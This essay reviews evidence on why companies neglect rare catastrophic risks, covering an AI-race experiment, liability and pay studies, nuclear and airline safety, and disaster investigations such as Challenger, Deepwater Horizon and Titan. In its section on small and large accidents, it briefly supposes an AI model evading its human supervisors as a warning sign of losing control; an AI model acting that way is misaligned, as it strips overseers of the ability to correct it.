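None of these experiments included a rival. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, paired them and asked each to represent a company in a race for "technological supremacy". Their main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions.

In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. A player who chose it against a Safe rival earned 2.4 points, and the rival earned 0.6. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had moved furthest won another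 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them.

Only the winner then faced the risk of a setback, which would wipe out everything that player had earned in the race. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

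The table gives a player's average earnings, in points, from a nine-round race against a rival who always chooses Safe.

| Player's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | 109 | 49 | 12 |

A player could beat a rival who never chose Unsafe by choosing it just once, and doing so raised the player's average earnings by at least two-thirds at every level of maximum risk. Always choosing Unsafe against such a rival was a good strategy only when the maximum risk was 10%. A self-interested player should therefore have taken some risk in every group, but much less when the maximum risk was high.

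Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices.

Neither prediction held. Participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups, even though at that rate a winner had a 33% chance of a setback in one group and a 51% chance in the other. Before the race, the researchers had measured participants' attitudes to risk by asking them to pick one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. People who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

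The researchers added the group with a maximum risk of 10% after seeing how people behaved in the first two groups. Its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time, so participants did not ignore the level of risk altogether. However, 69% of this group were South African, compared with 23% and 43% of the other two. Once the researchers adjusted for nationality and other differences, the level of risk no longer reliably predicted choices after the first round.

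The researchers then looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had just done so. Among players who had just chosen Safe and were roughly level in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. The ratio was only about 1.3, and could be due to chance (p = 0.057), in the kind of analysis the researchers had preregistered, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout.

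The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Among players who had just chosen Safe against a Safe rival, those further ahead were less likely to switch to Unsafe. This effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis, and barely so (p = 0.048). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, however, those further ahead were somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again.

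If losing players were reckless, the game's rules could be another reason. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, so someone with no hope of catching up could choose Unsafe without danger and earn more in every remaining round. A real AI company, by contrast, can cause an accident even when it is losing the race.

### What the race means for founders

The experiment counts against the simplest version of the founder hypothesis, in which people who like gambling take more dangerous risks in every situation. The data are compatible with the boldest gamblers choosing Unsafe about six percentage points more often than the most cautious ones, but not with a much bigger difference. If the heads of AI companies behaved like this, replacing a bold chief executive with a cautious one would make little difference while the race continued.

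Temperament could still matter in ways the experiment could not detect. One choice among six gambles is a rough measure of attitude to risk. People who chose Unsafe in the first round, before seeing any of their rival's choices, also tended to choose it later, which may reflect a lasting tendency that the gambles did not measure. The researchers also assigned every participant to the race, whereas founders choose to enter one. A liking for competition, such as Holm and colleagues found in chief executives around Shanghai, would mainly affect who enters.

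Players also had little room to be overconfident, because each player's current risk of a setback was on the screen throughout. An AI founder has no such display and may believe the risk is low. The participants were members of the public playing for a fixed £2 and a bonus of at most £5, so the experiment is also a poor guide to how people behave with a fortune or a life's work at stake.

Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should aim to reduce competitive pressure as well as individual risk-taking. Their experiment cannot show that competition made people reckless, because it had no comparison group without a rival. The link between players' choices and their rival's last move is also a correlation, since each choice depended on everything earlier in the race. Other contest experiments they review give more direct support. People often take greater risks when doing so improves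 their position relative to others, when they are unlikely to win, or when the winner takes most of the prize, though results vary with the rules and the participants.

### Risks to other people

An Unsafe choice in the race could deprive a rival of points or the prize, but the setback it risked would hurt only the player who made it. The insurance and button-pressing experiments also involved people's own money. These experiments can show people neglecting a rare loss that they would bear themselves, which is harder to explain than neglecting a loss to others, because self-interest should make them careful. They don't show how much more or less careful people would be if the rare loss fell on strangers.

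Mullins and Forlani came closer to that question by telling some chief executives that they were using investors' money, but the groups were too small for firm conclusions. The prospect of a shared catastrophe might make players in an AI race more careful, out of concern for the people they could harm, or less careful, if they reasoned, as in Tan's model, that the rival would cause the same disaster anyway.

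## Statistical studies of firms in hazardous industries

Unlike the laboratory experiments, records from drilling, chemicals, aviation and nuclear power cover real accidents and large sums of money. But companies are not randomly assigned careless owners or bold chief executives, so it is hard to tell what effect these have. For example, if companies that pay in stock options recall more products, the options might cause the recalls, or companies with risky products might prefer to pay in options.

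A natural experiment avoids part of this problem. In a natural experiment, a law or court ruling changes the position of some companies but not similar ones, for reasons unrelated to how careful they are. Suppose accidents fall from ten a year to six among companies that a new law covers, and from ten to nine among those it doesn't. Accidents in the first group would probably have fallen by one anyway, so the law's estimated effect is three fewer accidents a year. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works only if accidents in the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

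### Making companies pay for damage

An exhausted oil well can pollute its surroundings unless its owner plugs it. If the owner goes out of business first, the well becomes an "orphan" and somebody else has to deal with it. In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring all oil and gas producers to post a bond, a guarantee that covers damage the producer fails to pay for. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers set the price of the bond according to a producer's finances and safety record. A producer that had counted on bankruptcy to escape its cleanup costs now had to pay for them in advance.

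The requirement applied to each company from its next annual licence renewal, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state regulator assigns the renewal months, so companies could not choose when to comply. The online appendix to *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) gives the share of producers that left the industry each year, with years starting in March.

| Size of company | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
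|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 10.0% | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 8.4% | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 6.0% | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 5.0% | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 5.3% | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

More than a quarter of the smallest companies left the industry in the year the requirement took effect, while the exit rate among the largest barely changed. Some small companies may have left earlier, after the law passed but before it took effect. Boomhower estimates that the requirement raised the industry's exit rate by 5 to 7 percentage points, from about 10%. Oil and gas output at the smaller companies also fell by about 5% when they renewed their licences and came under the requirement. Renewals in the three years before and the three years after had no measurable effect on output, so renewal itself was not the cause.

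Departing companies left about 16 orphan wells a month before the change and about three afterwards. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23%. The American Economic Association notes that small drillers accounted for this drop and that large ones showed no meaningful change. Part of the improvement came from better practice, and part came from the companies with the worst records leaving and their production passing to larger, more law-abiding firms.

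Blowouts, which are uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas from a well, are the closest thing in the data to a disaster. They fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs. This is the least certain of the results, because Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual companies and had to use statewide totals. When Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison, the estimated fall was 51%, with a margin of error from about 5% to 97%.

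Four-fifths of Texas producers took in less than about $1.05 million a year, so the study supports the judgment-proof theory among companies that could not pay for even ordinary damage. A frontier AI company could pay for a moderate accident, as a large driller could, but it could no more pay for a catastrophe than a tiny driller could pay for ordinary damage. Texas insurers could also look up a driller's record, whereas an insurer of AI catastrophes would have no past cases to examine.

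Companies can sometimes get rid of a liability by selling the asset that carries it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that American oil and gas wells change hands often, and that wells with low revenue are especially likely to go to companies with lower revenue. After a transfer, wells produce about as much as similar wells but are less likely to be plugged. This is consistent with sellers passing cleanup costs to buyers who will never pay them. But owners choose which wells to sell, so the wells they sell may also be the hardest to plug.

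A large company can protect itself in a similar way by putting hazardous work in a subsidiary, a separate company that it owns. If the subsidiary goes bankrupt, the parent normally loses only what it invested. The American law on toxic waste sites, known as Superfund, left it unclear when a parent had to pay to clean up an insolvent subsidiary's site. Federal appeals courts in some regions held parents liable if they controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to. Courts elsewhere held them liable only in narrow circumstances, such as fraud. In 1998 the Supreme Court rejected the broad tests in *United States v. Bestfoods*, which gave parents with plants in the first group of regions the protection that parents elsewhere already had.

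*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) used this ruling to study 6,953 parent companies, with an average of 2.8 plants each, from 1994 to 2003. It compared plants with the same parent, and plants that used the same chemicals, on either side of the old legal divide. In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection increased their toxic ground pollution by about 5% to 9% relative to the others. They also made 15% to 17% fewer changes to equipment and processes to reduce pollution. Output and employment did not measurably change, so the extra pollution did not come from higher production.

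As the theory predicts, the increase came mainly from subsidiaries with weak finances and from parents that were close to financial distress or already had cleanup obligations. As the theory also predicts, it came mainly from companies whose executives' pay rose with share price volatility, as it does when they hold stock options.

The companies reported their own emissions, but they had little reason to lie, because false reports carried penalties and high emissions did not. The larger limitation is that ground pollution is a routine by-product that a company can measure and plan for. Akey and Appel show that companies spend less on preventing harm when they expect to pay for less of it, but not how companies respond when the harm is a disaster that has never happened. The effect of 5% to 9% is also fairly modest, perhaps because other laws still regulated waste at working plants.

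Lee and Bansal examined 7,400 American businesses belonging to the 67 largest chemical groups and found that the most polluting sites were usually many layers of ownership below the parent company, according to the Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*. The headline's "hide" implies a motive, but a chemical group might also end up with this structure because it bought other companies and left them as they were.

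### Stock options and executives' own stakes

Stock options let an executive share in gains but not losses, so companies that use them heavily might have more accidents. Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015) tested this with product recalls in *Throwing Caution to the Wind*. They studied companies with at least $10 million in sales and assets in two industries that the US Food and Drug Administration regulates closely, as Public Citizen notes. Companies that gave their chief executives a larger share of their pay in options were more likely to have a recall later, and had more recalls.

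Boards often grant options because they think their chief executives are too cautious (Gilroy 2015, *Throwing caution to the wind*). A board that wants faster product launches may therefore grant options and also press for speed in other ways. If so, companies that grant more options would have more recalls even if the options had no effect. Recalls are also an imperfect sign of carelessness, because a company that acts on the defects it finds has more recalls than one that keeps quiet about them.

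The link between options and recalls was weaker when the chief executive had founded the company or had been in the job for a long time. One likely reason is that founders usually own a lot of shares already, so a new grant of options changes their incentives less. They may also care more about the company's reputation.

The finding by Wowak and colleagues suggests that changing a founder's pay would affect recalls less than changing a hired chief executive's, but it doesn't show which of them is more careful or that founders had fewer recalls. Suppose a larger share of options goes with a rise in the yearly chance of a recall from 6% to 10% under hired chief executives, and from 11% to 12% under founders. The link between options and recalls is weaker for founders, but their companies have more recalls at either level of option pay.

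A common remedy for the problem with options is to have executives own a large stake that they can lose. The 2008 financial crisis tested whether such stakes had made bank executives careful. *Bank CEO incentives and the credit crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2011) found no evidence that banks did better in the crisis if their chief executives' incentives matched shareholders' interests more closely, and some evidence that they did worse. Banks that had given their chief executives more options, or a larger share of their pay in cash bonuses, did no worse than others.

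The bank chiefs did not reduce their shareholdings before the crisis, and they suffered extremely large losses. If they had understood the danger and expected other people to bear it, they would have had good reason to sell. It seems more likely that they underestimated the risk, and a larger stake would not correct that mistake.

Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) found in *The Wages of Failure* that the top five executives at both Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that collapsed in 2008, had cashed out large amounts of performance-based pay since 2000. The paper therefore rejects the idea that executives of the failed banks lost almost everything. An executive can lose a fortune in a crash and still make more than a cautious strategy would have paid. For example, over eight years of risky business, an executive might receive $80 million in bonuses and share sales, plus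 a stake that reaches $100 million and then becomes worthless. If a cautious strategy would have paid $60 million in total, the risky one paid $20 million more.

According to Bhagat and Bolton (2011), Fahlenbrach and Stulz conclude that bank chiefs' incentives cannot be blamed for the crisis. Bebchuk and colleagues claim only that pay may have influenced risk-taking and that the possibility deserves to be taken seriously. Their case study shows what the executives kept, but it does not compare their banks with banks that survived. Fahlenbrach and Stulz's comparison across banks is broader but still correlational, because bank boards chose how to pay their chiefs.

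Neither study provides much reassurance about AI founders with large shareholdings. A stake can align a founder with the other shareholders, who have limited liability and don't bear the harm to outsiders. The bank chiefs' losses also suggest that a leader's large stake won't protect a company from a danger the leader doesn't see.

### Pressure for profit

Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, found that workplace injury rates fell and stayed lower after private-equity firms bought publicly traded American companies. The companies also committed fewer violations of federal workplace-safety rules. Private-equity firms might be expected to save money on safety, since they buy companies, often with borrowed money, and try to sell them later at a profit. Injury rates fell by 11% to 15%, according to the University of Georgia's *Study finds private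 equity buyouts create safer workplaces*. The companies cut jobs mainly at workplaces where injuries were already less common, so eliminating dangerous jobs does not explain the lower injury rates.

A 2018 draft of *Private equity buyouts and workplace safety* reported no such fall at companies that were already private, and linked the improvement to relief from stock-market pressure for short-term results. If that explanation is right, an AI company that lists its shares could come under more pressure to neglect safety. But private-equity firms may pick badly run companies that would have improved under any new owner. Injuries to workers also cost their employer money in a way that harm to strangers may not.

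In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Rose studied accidents at 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable airlines had higher rates of accidents and of less serious incidents, particularly among smaller carriers. An airline short of money may save on maintenance or training, but poor management could also cause both the low profits and the accidents.

Madsen, a researcher at Brigham Young University (BYU), used later data on 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their profits were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. BYU reported that each 10% deviation from an airline's profit goal was associated with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. The least safe airlines were therefore those close enough to their target that a small saving might determine whether they reached it. Madsen does not think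 managers consciously cut safety spending to meet their targets.

The two results only partly conflict, because the studies measured different things. Rose measured an airline's profitability, while Madsen compared its performance with a target based on what it was used to, so an airline with poor profits year after year could be exactly on target. Still, if a shortage of money were the whole explanation, airlines far below their targets should not have been among the safest. An AI company would be hard to place in either study, because it can lose billions of dollars in a year while its investors consider it a great success.

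Nuclear power provides a comparison closer to a natural experiment. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, American utilities with state-regulated prices sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies that had to compete on price. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared these reactors with those that regulated utilities kept, and found that safety improved after the sales. The sold reactors had fewer fires, fewer malfunctions that forced an unplanned change in power, and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation.

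They also produced substantially more electricity, although running more hours could have exposed them to more accidents. In a 2014 summary of the research, Hausman suggests that both improvements had the same cause. A working reactor was very profitable in a competitive market, so the owners had good reason to maintain the equipment and avoid shutdowns. Regulated utilities could pass many of their costs on to customers and had less to lose from a shutdown.

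The improvement may be smaller than it first appeared. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) corrected several problems with the data and methods in this line of research and found a much weaker effect on emergency shutdowns. Without 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Still, neither analysis found that profit-seeking owners made the reactors less safe.

Hausman attributes much of this to the regulator, which could shut down a plant it considered unsafe and so cost the owner revenue. Hausman also warns that the result might not hold for a plant about to close, since its owner has no future profits to protect. No U.S. agency has comparable power over frontier AI models, so the fear of a shutdown gives AI companies much less reason to be careful than it gave reactor owners.

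### Chief executives' personal appetite for risk

Researchers have also used company records to test whether a chief executive's temperament affects the business. *CEO Personal Risk-Taking and Corporate Policies* (Cain and McKeon, 2016) treats a private pilot licence as a sign that a chief executive enjoys risk. Companies led by pilots had more volatile share prices, even after allowing for pay that rewarded risk-taking. An earlier version of the study compared 179 pilots with more than 2,900 other chief executives, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Flying CEOs*. The typical pilot's company used about 15% more debt and was 1.34 times as likely to buy other companies.

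Those acquisitions also tended to be more successful, so the pilots were not simply reckless. A volatile share price can reflect good surprises as well as bad ones. Learning to fly involves a lot of training in avoiding accidents, so a licence is an ambiguous sign of carelessness.

Bernile, Bhagwat and Rau (*What doesn't kill you will only make you more risk-loving*, 2017) studied chief executives who had lived through fatal natural disasters early in life. Those who had experienced a disaster without extremely bad consequences ran their companies more aggressively, with differences in debt, cash reserves and acquisitions, while those who had seen extremely bad consequences were more conservative. The first group resembles the people in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments who chose riskier options after hearing about a near miss.

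A child doesn't choose to live through a disaster, and a company's later strategy can't have caused it. In that respect the study has a better source of variation than one based on flying, which people take up by choice. But boards choose CEOs, and a board that already wants to expand may look for a bold candidate. Bernile and colleagues recommend that boards consider candidates' early experiences when judging whether their attitudes suit the company. If boards already select for such attitudes, part of the link reflects what the boards wanted.

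Both studies measured financial risk, which falls mainly on shareholders and lenders. A chief executive might borrow heavily to buy a competitor and still be extremely careful about safety, so the debts of a company run by a pilot don't show how that pilot would treat a small chance of killing strangers.

### Why liability has the best evidence

The evidence that liability affects behaviour comes from two natural experiments, one among Texas oil and gas producers, where the smallest reacted most, and one among plants in many industries, where financially weak companies did. The sale of reactors was a reasonable natural experiment on profit-seeking ownership, and it gives no evidence that such owners neglect safety under a strong regulator. The findings on stock options, airline profits and executives' personalities are mainly correlations. The buyout study is stronger than these because it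 followed workplaces before and after a change of owner, but weaker than the natural experiments because the new owners chose which companies to buy.

This ranking partly reflects what researchers can study. Legislatures and courts change the rules on a known date, often for only some companies, so researchers can compare those companies with the rest. No law assigns bolder chief executives to some companies and not others. The nearest equivalent might be a chief executive's sudden death, which forces a company to change leaders at a time it did not choose. The lack of similar evidence about temperament is therefore a poor reason to conclude that temperament doesn't matter.

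Akey and Appel's result on pay suggests indirectly that pay and liability may work together. When the court ruling gave companies a new opportunity to pollute at other people's expense, those that rewarded executives for volatility took more advantage of it. Studying either pay or liability alone could miss part of the effect. But the companies had chosen their own pay schemes, and those that rewarded volatility may have differed in other ways.

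### Whether small accidents predict large ones

Nearly all of these studies count frequent events, such as rule violations, injuries and recalls, because disasters are too rare to compare. Suppose the chance of a meltdown is one in 10,000 per reactor each year, and new owners raise it fivefold at 50 reactors. The chance of no meltdown at those 50 reactors over the next ten years is 78%, compared with 95% if the risk had not changed. A researcher who saw no meltdowns could not tell whether the risk had risen. Hausman acknowledges that the risk of catastrophe, which matters most, cannot be measured directly, and therefore assumes that smaller events rise and fall with it.

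That presumption is reasonable if a disaster is a small accident that escalated. The yearly chance of a disaster is then roughly the number of incidents multiplied by the chance that each one escalates. With 100 incidents a year and a one-in-10,000 chance of escalation, the risk is about 1%. Halving the incidents halves the risk, as long as the chance of escalation stays the same. But if the company halves its incidents while neglecting its backup systems, so that one incident in 2,500 escalates, the risk doubles to 2% even though its safety record looks twice as good.

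A company can have a financial reason to prevent frequent, smaller incidents but not catastrophes. Suppose the owner of a reactor can buy either of two safety programmes, each costing $5 million a year. The first prevents one shutdown a year, which would have cost the owner $20 million. The second cuts the yearly chance of a meltdown from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000. If a meltdown would do $300 billion of harm, the second programme saves society $15 million a year on average. But if the owner has only $3 billion to lose, it saves the owner just $150,000. The owner therefore buys only the first programme, so incidents become less frequent but the risk of a meltdown may hardly change.

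Some measures, such as emergency shutdowns, are also hard to interpret. Fewer shutdowns can mean that less is going wrong, or that operators have become more reluctant to stop a reactor when they see a warning sign. Hausman's other measures partly resolve this ambiguity, because reluctance to shut down would not explain fewer fires or lower radiation exposure.

The Texas data allow a rare comparison between small harms and more serious ones. After the bond law, violations fell by 23% and blowouts by 69%. Both would be expected to fall if the same careless drillers had caused both, but someone who saw only the violations would have badly underestimated the improvement. The blowout figure has a wide margin of error, so the exact ratio between the two declines is unreliable, and even a blowout is usually far smaller than the disasters people fear from AI.

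Small accidents are more informative about the risk of a disaster when the same kind of fault could cause both, as with the faults on earlier Space Shuttle flights. Even a more complete count of injuries in NASA's workshops would have been much less useful.

Everyday errors by an AI model may be more like the workshop injuries. Competition can reduce them, as in Tsoy's model, without making a catastrophe less likely. Improvements that make an AI model more reliable might also make it more capable, so that a rare failure would do more harm. An incident in which a model evaded its human supervisors would be a better guide to the risk of losing control of AI, even if the incident did no damage.

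## Accident investigations and industries that reduced rare disasters

Official investigators read internal documents and question the people who made the decisions, so they can learn more than counts of fires, injuries and recalls show. Some of the best evidence on how organisations treat warnings comes from their investigations of the Space Shuttle Challenger, the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, the Boeing 737 MAX, the Titan submersible and a self-driving Uber car. In each case there were signs of danger beforehand, but people went ahead because of a schedule, a budget or misplaced confidence.

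### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its two solid-fuel rockets, and hot gas escaped. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the rockets, had advised against launching because the cold would stiffen the O-rings. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it over their engineers' objections.

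Gas had damaged O-rings on earlier flights. The physicist Feynman wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report, that officials claimed a "safety factor of three" because the erosion on one flight had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a test. He compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. The bridge has no safety factor, because the beam should not have cracked.

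Working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight at roughly 1 in 100, and managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one. Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight. If the true risk was 1 in 100, the chance of completing the first 24 flights without a loss was 79%, so those flights were hardly any evidence for the managers' figure. NASA eventually lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

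Better evidence was available from earlier solid-fuel rockets, which had failed in 121 of nearly 2,900 flights. Feynman thought great care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew, and argued that the chance of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure. The managers may have exaggerated the Shuttle's safety to keep government money coming, which would be a response to an incentive, or they may have sincerely underestimated the risk because they communicated so badly with their engineers. Feynman left both possibilities open, even though he had access to the records and the engineers.

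The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different account in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), describing a process she called the normalisation of deviance. Engineers see damage that the design does not allow for, study it and judge it acceptable. When the next flight succeeds, that amount of damage becomes normal, and they compare the next, slightly worse case with the new standard. Vaughan found that NASA's managers had mostly followed the agency's rules and had not knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. If that is right, an organisation can come to accept a terrible risk without anyone in it being reckless.

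Feynman found that standards had slipped in a similar way for the Shuttle's main engines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure, but some at NASA proposed counting only a blade that had broken completely, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman blamed the schedule more than Vaughan did. He wrote that engineers couldn't work fast enough to meet the original safety criteria, so officials altered the criteria, "often with apparently logical arguments", to let flights leave on time.

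The Shuttle's flight software was an exception. A separate team tested each program as a suspicious customer would, and treated any error as very serious. Feynman did not see standards slipping there, although managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests because the tests found so few errors. The software group belonged to the same agency and faced the same launch dates as the rest of the Shuttle program, which suggests that its procedures kept its standards from slipping.

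NASA lost the shuttle Columbia and seven more people in 2003, after managers had grown used to insulating foam striking the spacecraft during launch.

### Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010 gas and oil burst out of a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico and destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. The accident killed 11 people and spilled more than 200 million gallons of oil, according to *Commission won't be last word on Gulf oil spill* (2011). Transocean owned the rig, and Halliburton had supplied the cement meant to seal the well.

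The companies had not tested the cement mixture adequately. The crew then misread a failed test of the seal as a success. They removed heavy drilling mud from the well, though it would have helped keep the oil and gas down, and paid too little attention to the first signs of a blowout.

The presidential commission on the Macondo oil spill wrote that many of the decisions that raised the risk, "whether purposeful or not", "clearly saved those companies significant time (and money)" (quoted in University of Alaska Anchorage, *Oil Spill Commission cites avoidable 'management failure' as Macondo blowout cause*, 2011). It also concluded that officials had acted without fully appreciating the risks (Safety+Health, *Blame to go around*). The commission therefore did not accuse the companies of deliberately trading lives for money.

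A manager can see how much a shortcut saves much more easily than how much danger it adds. BP later put the cost of the Deepwater Horizon disaster at about $65 billion. Suppose a shortcut saved the company $1 million and raised the chance of such a blowout by a hundredth of a percentage point. Its expected cost would be $6.5 million, but only the saving would appear in that month's accounts. BP was rich enough to pay and survive, so being judgment-proof (too poor to pay for the harm it caused) doesn't explain its choices, and its own shareholders would have been better off with more caution.

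Four months before the Deepwater Horizon blowout, a well in the North Sea began to blow out in a near miss that Fitzsimmons, in *Macondo and the Presidential Commission*, calls "eerily similar". The incident did not become public for eight months, after the Deepwater Horizon had sunk. Safety+Health reports that lessons from near misses on other rigs never reached the Deepwater Horizon's crew.

On the day of the Deepwater Horizon blowout, BP and Transocean executives were visiting the rig, partly to celebrate seven years without an injury serious enough to keep anyone off work. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling distinguishes this kind of occupational safety from process safety, which concerns the risks of the operation as a whole. The rig's excellent record on injuries such as falls and crushed fingers did not reveal the danger of a blowout.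 Rusch's *Deepwater Horizon Commission Issues Report* gives the commission's conclusion that the companies' mistakes cast doubt on the safety culture of the entire industry.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2020) found that Boeing had been under "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with a new Airbus plane, and had made extensive efforts to cut costs and keep the programme on schedule.

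Unlike the owners of the oil rig, Boeing had a powerful regulator with decades of experience, the FAA. But FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). The agency also relied on Boeing employees to do some of its checking, and in several instances they did not alert it to possible safety problems.

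The crash in Indonesia also followed a near miss. The day before, the same software, MCAS, forced down the nose of the same aircraft. The crew switched off the motor that MCAS was using and landed safely, and the airline flew the plane again the next morning.

After that crash, the FAA calculated that leaving MCAS unchanged could lead to more than 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's life of about 45 years, Good Morning America reported. That is an average of one every three years. At that rate, the chance of another crash in any five months would be about 13%, and lower while the fleet was still small. Despite this alarming estimate, the FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. It sent pilots a warning and relied on them to control the danger in the meantime, but the second plane crashed before the software was ready.

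### The Titan submersible

OceanGate best fits the founder explanation. Stockton Rush co-founded the company in 2009 and became its chief executive in 2013. In June 2023 he was piloting its submersible, Titan, towards the wreck of the Titanic when it imploded, killing him and four others. Titan's hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder with titanium ends, whereas builders of deep-diving submersibles normally use steel or titanium.

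In January 2018 OceanGate's director of marine operations gave Rush a report on visible flaws in the carbon fibre of the first hull. The company dismissed the director that same month, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025). He complained to the federal workplace-safety agency, OceanGate sued him, and he dropped the complaint. In 2019 OceanGate found damage in that hull and had to build another.

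In July 2022 people heard a loud bang as Titan surfaced from its 80th dive. Rush looked at data from sensors in the hull and told the director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens". Titan then reached the Titanic twice more. The NTSB concluded that layers of the hull had probably separated after dive 80, and that OceanGate should have stopped using Titan immediately. The company left it outdoors in a car park for much of the following winter.

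OceanGate also relied on microphones to detect a failing hull early enough for the pilot to surface. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*, nobody had tested whether the warning would come in time.

Staff disagreed about OceanGate's attitude to safety. Some told the NTSB that Rush preached safety constantly and that they felt free to speak up. Others described a "toxic" place where managers ignored problems with the design. Both descriptions could be accurate. Employees on the last expedition considered the small boats that carried people to the launch platform the biggest hazard. Like the crew celebrating on the Deepwater Horizon, OceanGate may have focused on preventing injuries while overlooking the risk of a disaster, in this case from the hull.

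In *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025), the U.S. Coast Guard called the deaths aboard the Titan preventable and blamed them mainly on how OceanGate designed, certified, maintained and inspected the submersible. According to Deliso (2025), in *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight*, the Coast Guard singled out OceanGate's CEO, Rush, who had received repeated warnings about the submersible.

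The Transportation Safety Board of Canada put more weight on Rush's power than on his character. It found that OceanGate's view of what was dangerous was largely his own. Experts who disagreed met resistance and some left, and by 2023 the company lacked expertise in both engineering and marine operations. It probably no longer knew enough to recognize how much expertise it was missing. The board considers this a risk in any small company whose owner takes part in nearly every decision.

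Outsiders could have corrected him, but no country had registered Titan and no independent body had certified it, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Titan submersible operated without oversight* (2026). A Canadian fisheries official who joined a mission in 2021 noticed that it had neither certification nor insurance and told the fisheries department, but the marine safety regulator never learned of it.

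Rush risked his own life on these dives, so either he thought the risk was low or he accepted a high one. The Canadian board leans towards the first explanation, because OceanGate tended to disregard evidence against its assumptions about the hull. The case also weakens the argument that the heads of AI companies can be trusted because they would die in an extinction too. Fear of death would make them careful only if they believed they were in danger.

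### Uber's self-driving car

In March 2018 a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was then a private company backed by venture investors, and the product it was testing was mostly software.

Uber's automated test car detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before hitting her, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and discarded her previous path each time. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its human operators to expect them. The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but its designers had set it to wait a second before braking so that the car would not stop hard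 for false alarms.

The car, a Volvo, came with its own emergency braking, which might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Uber had switched it off because Volvo's radar and the radar in Uber's self-driving system could interfere with each other. After the crash, Uber's engineers changed the frequency of their radar and ran both systems.

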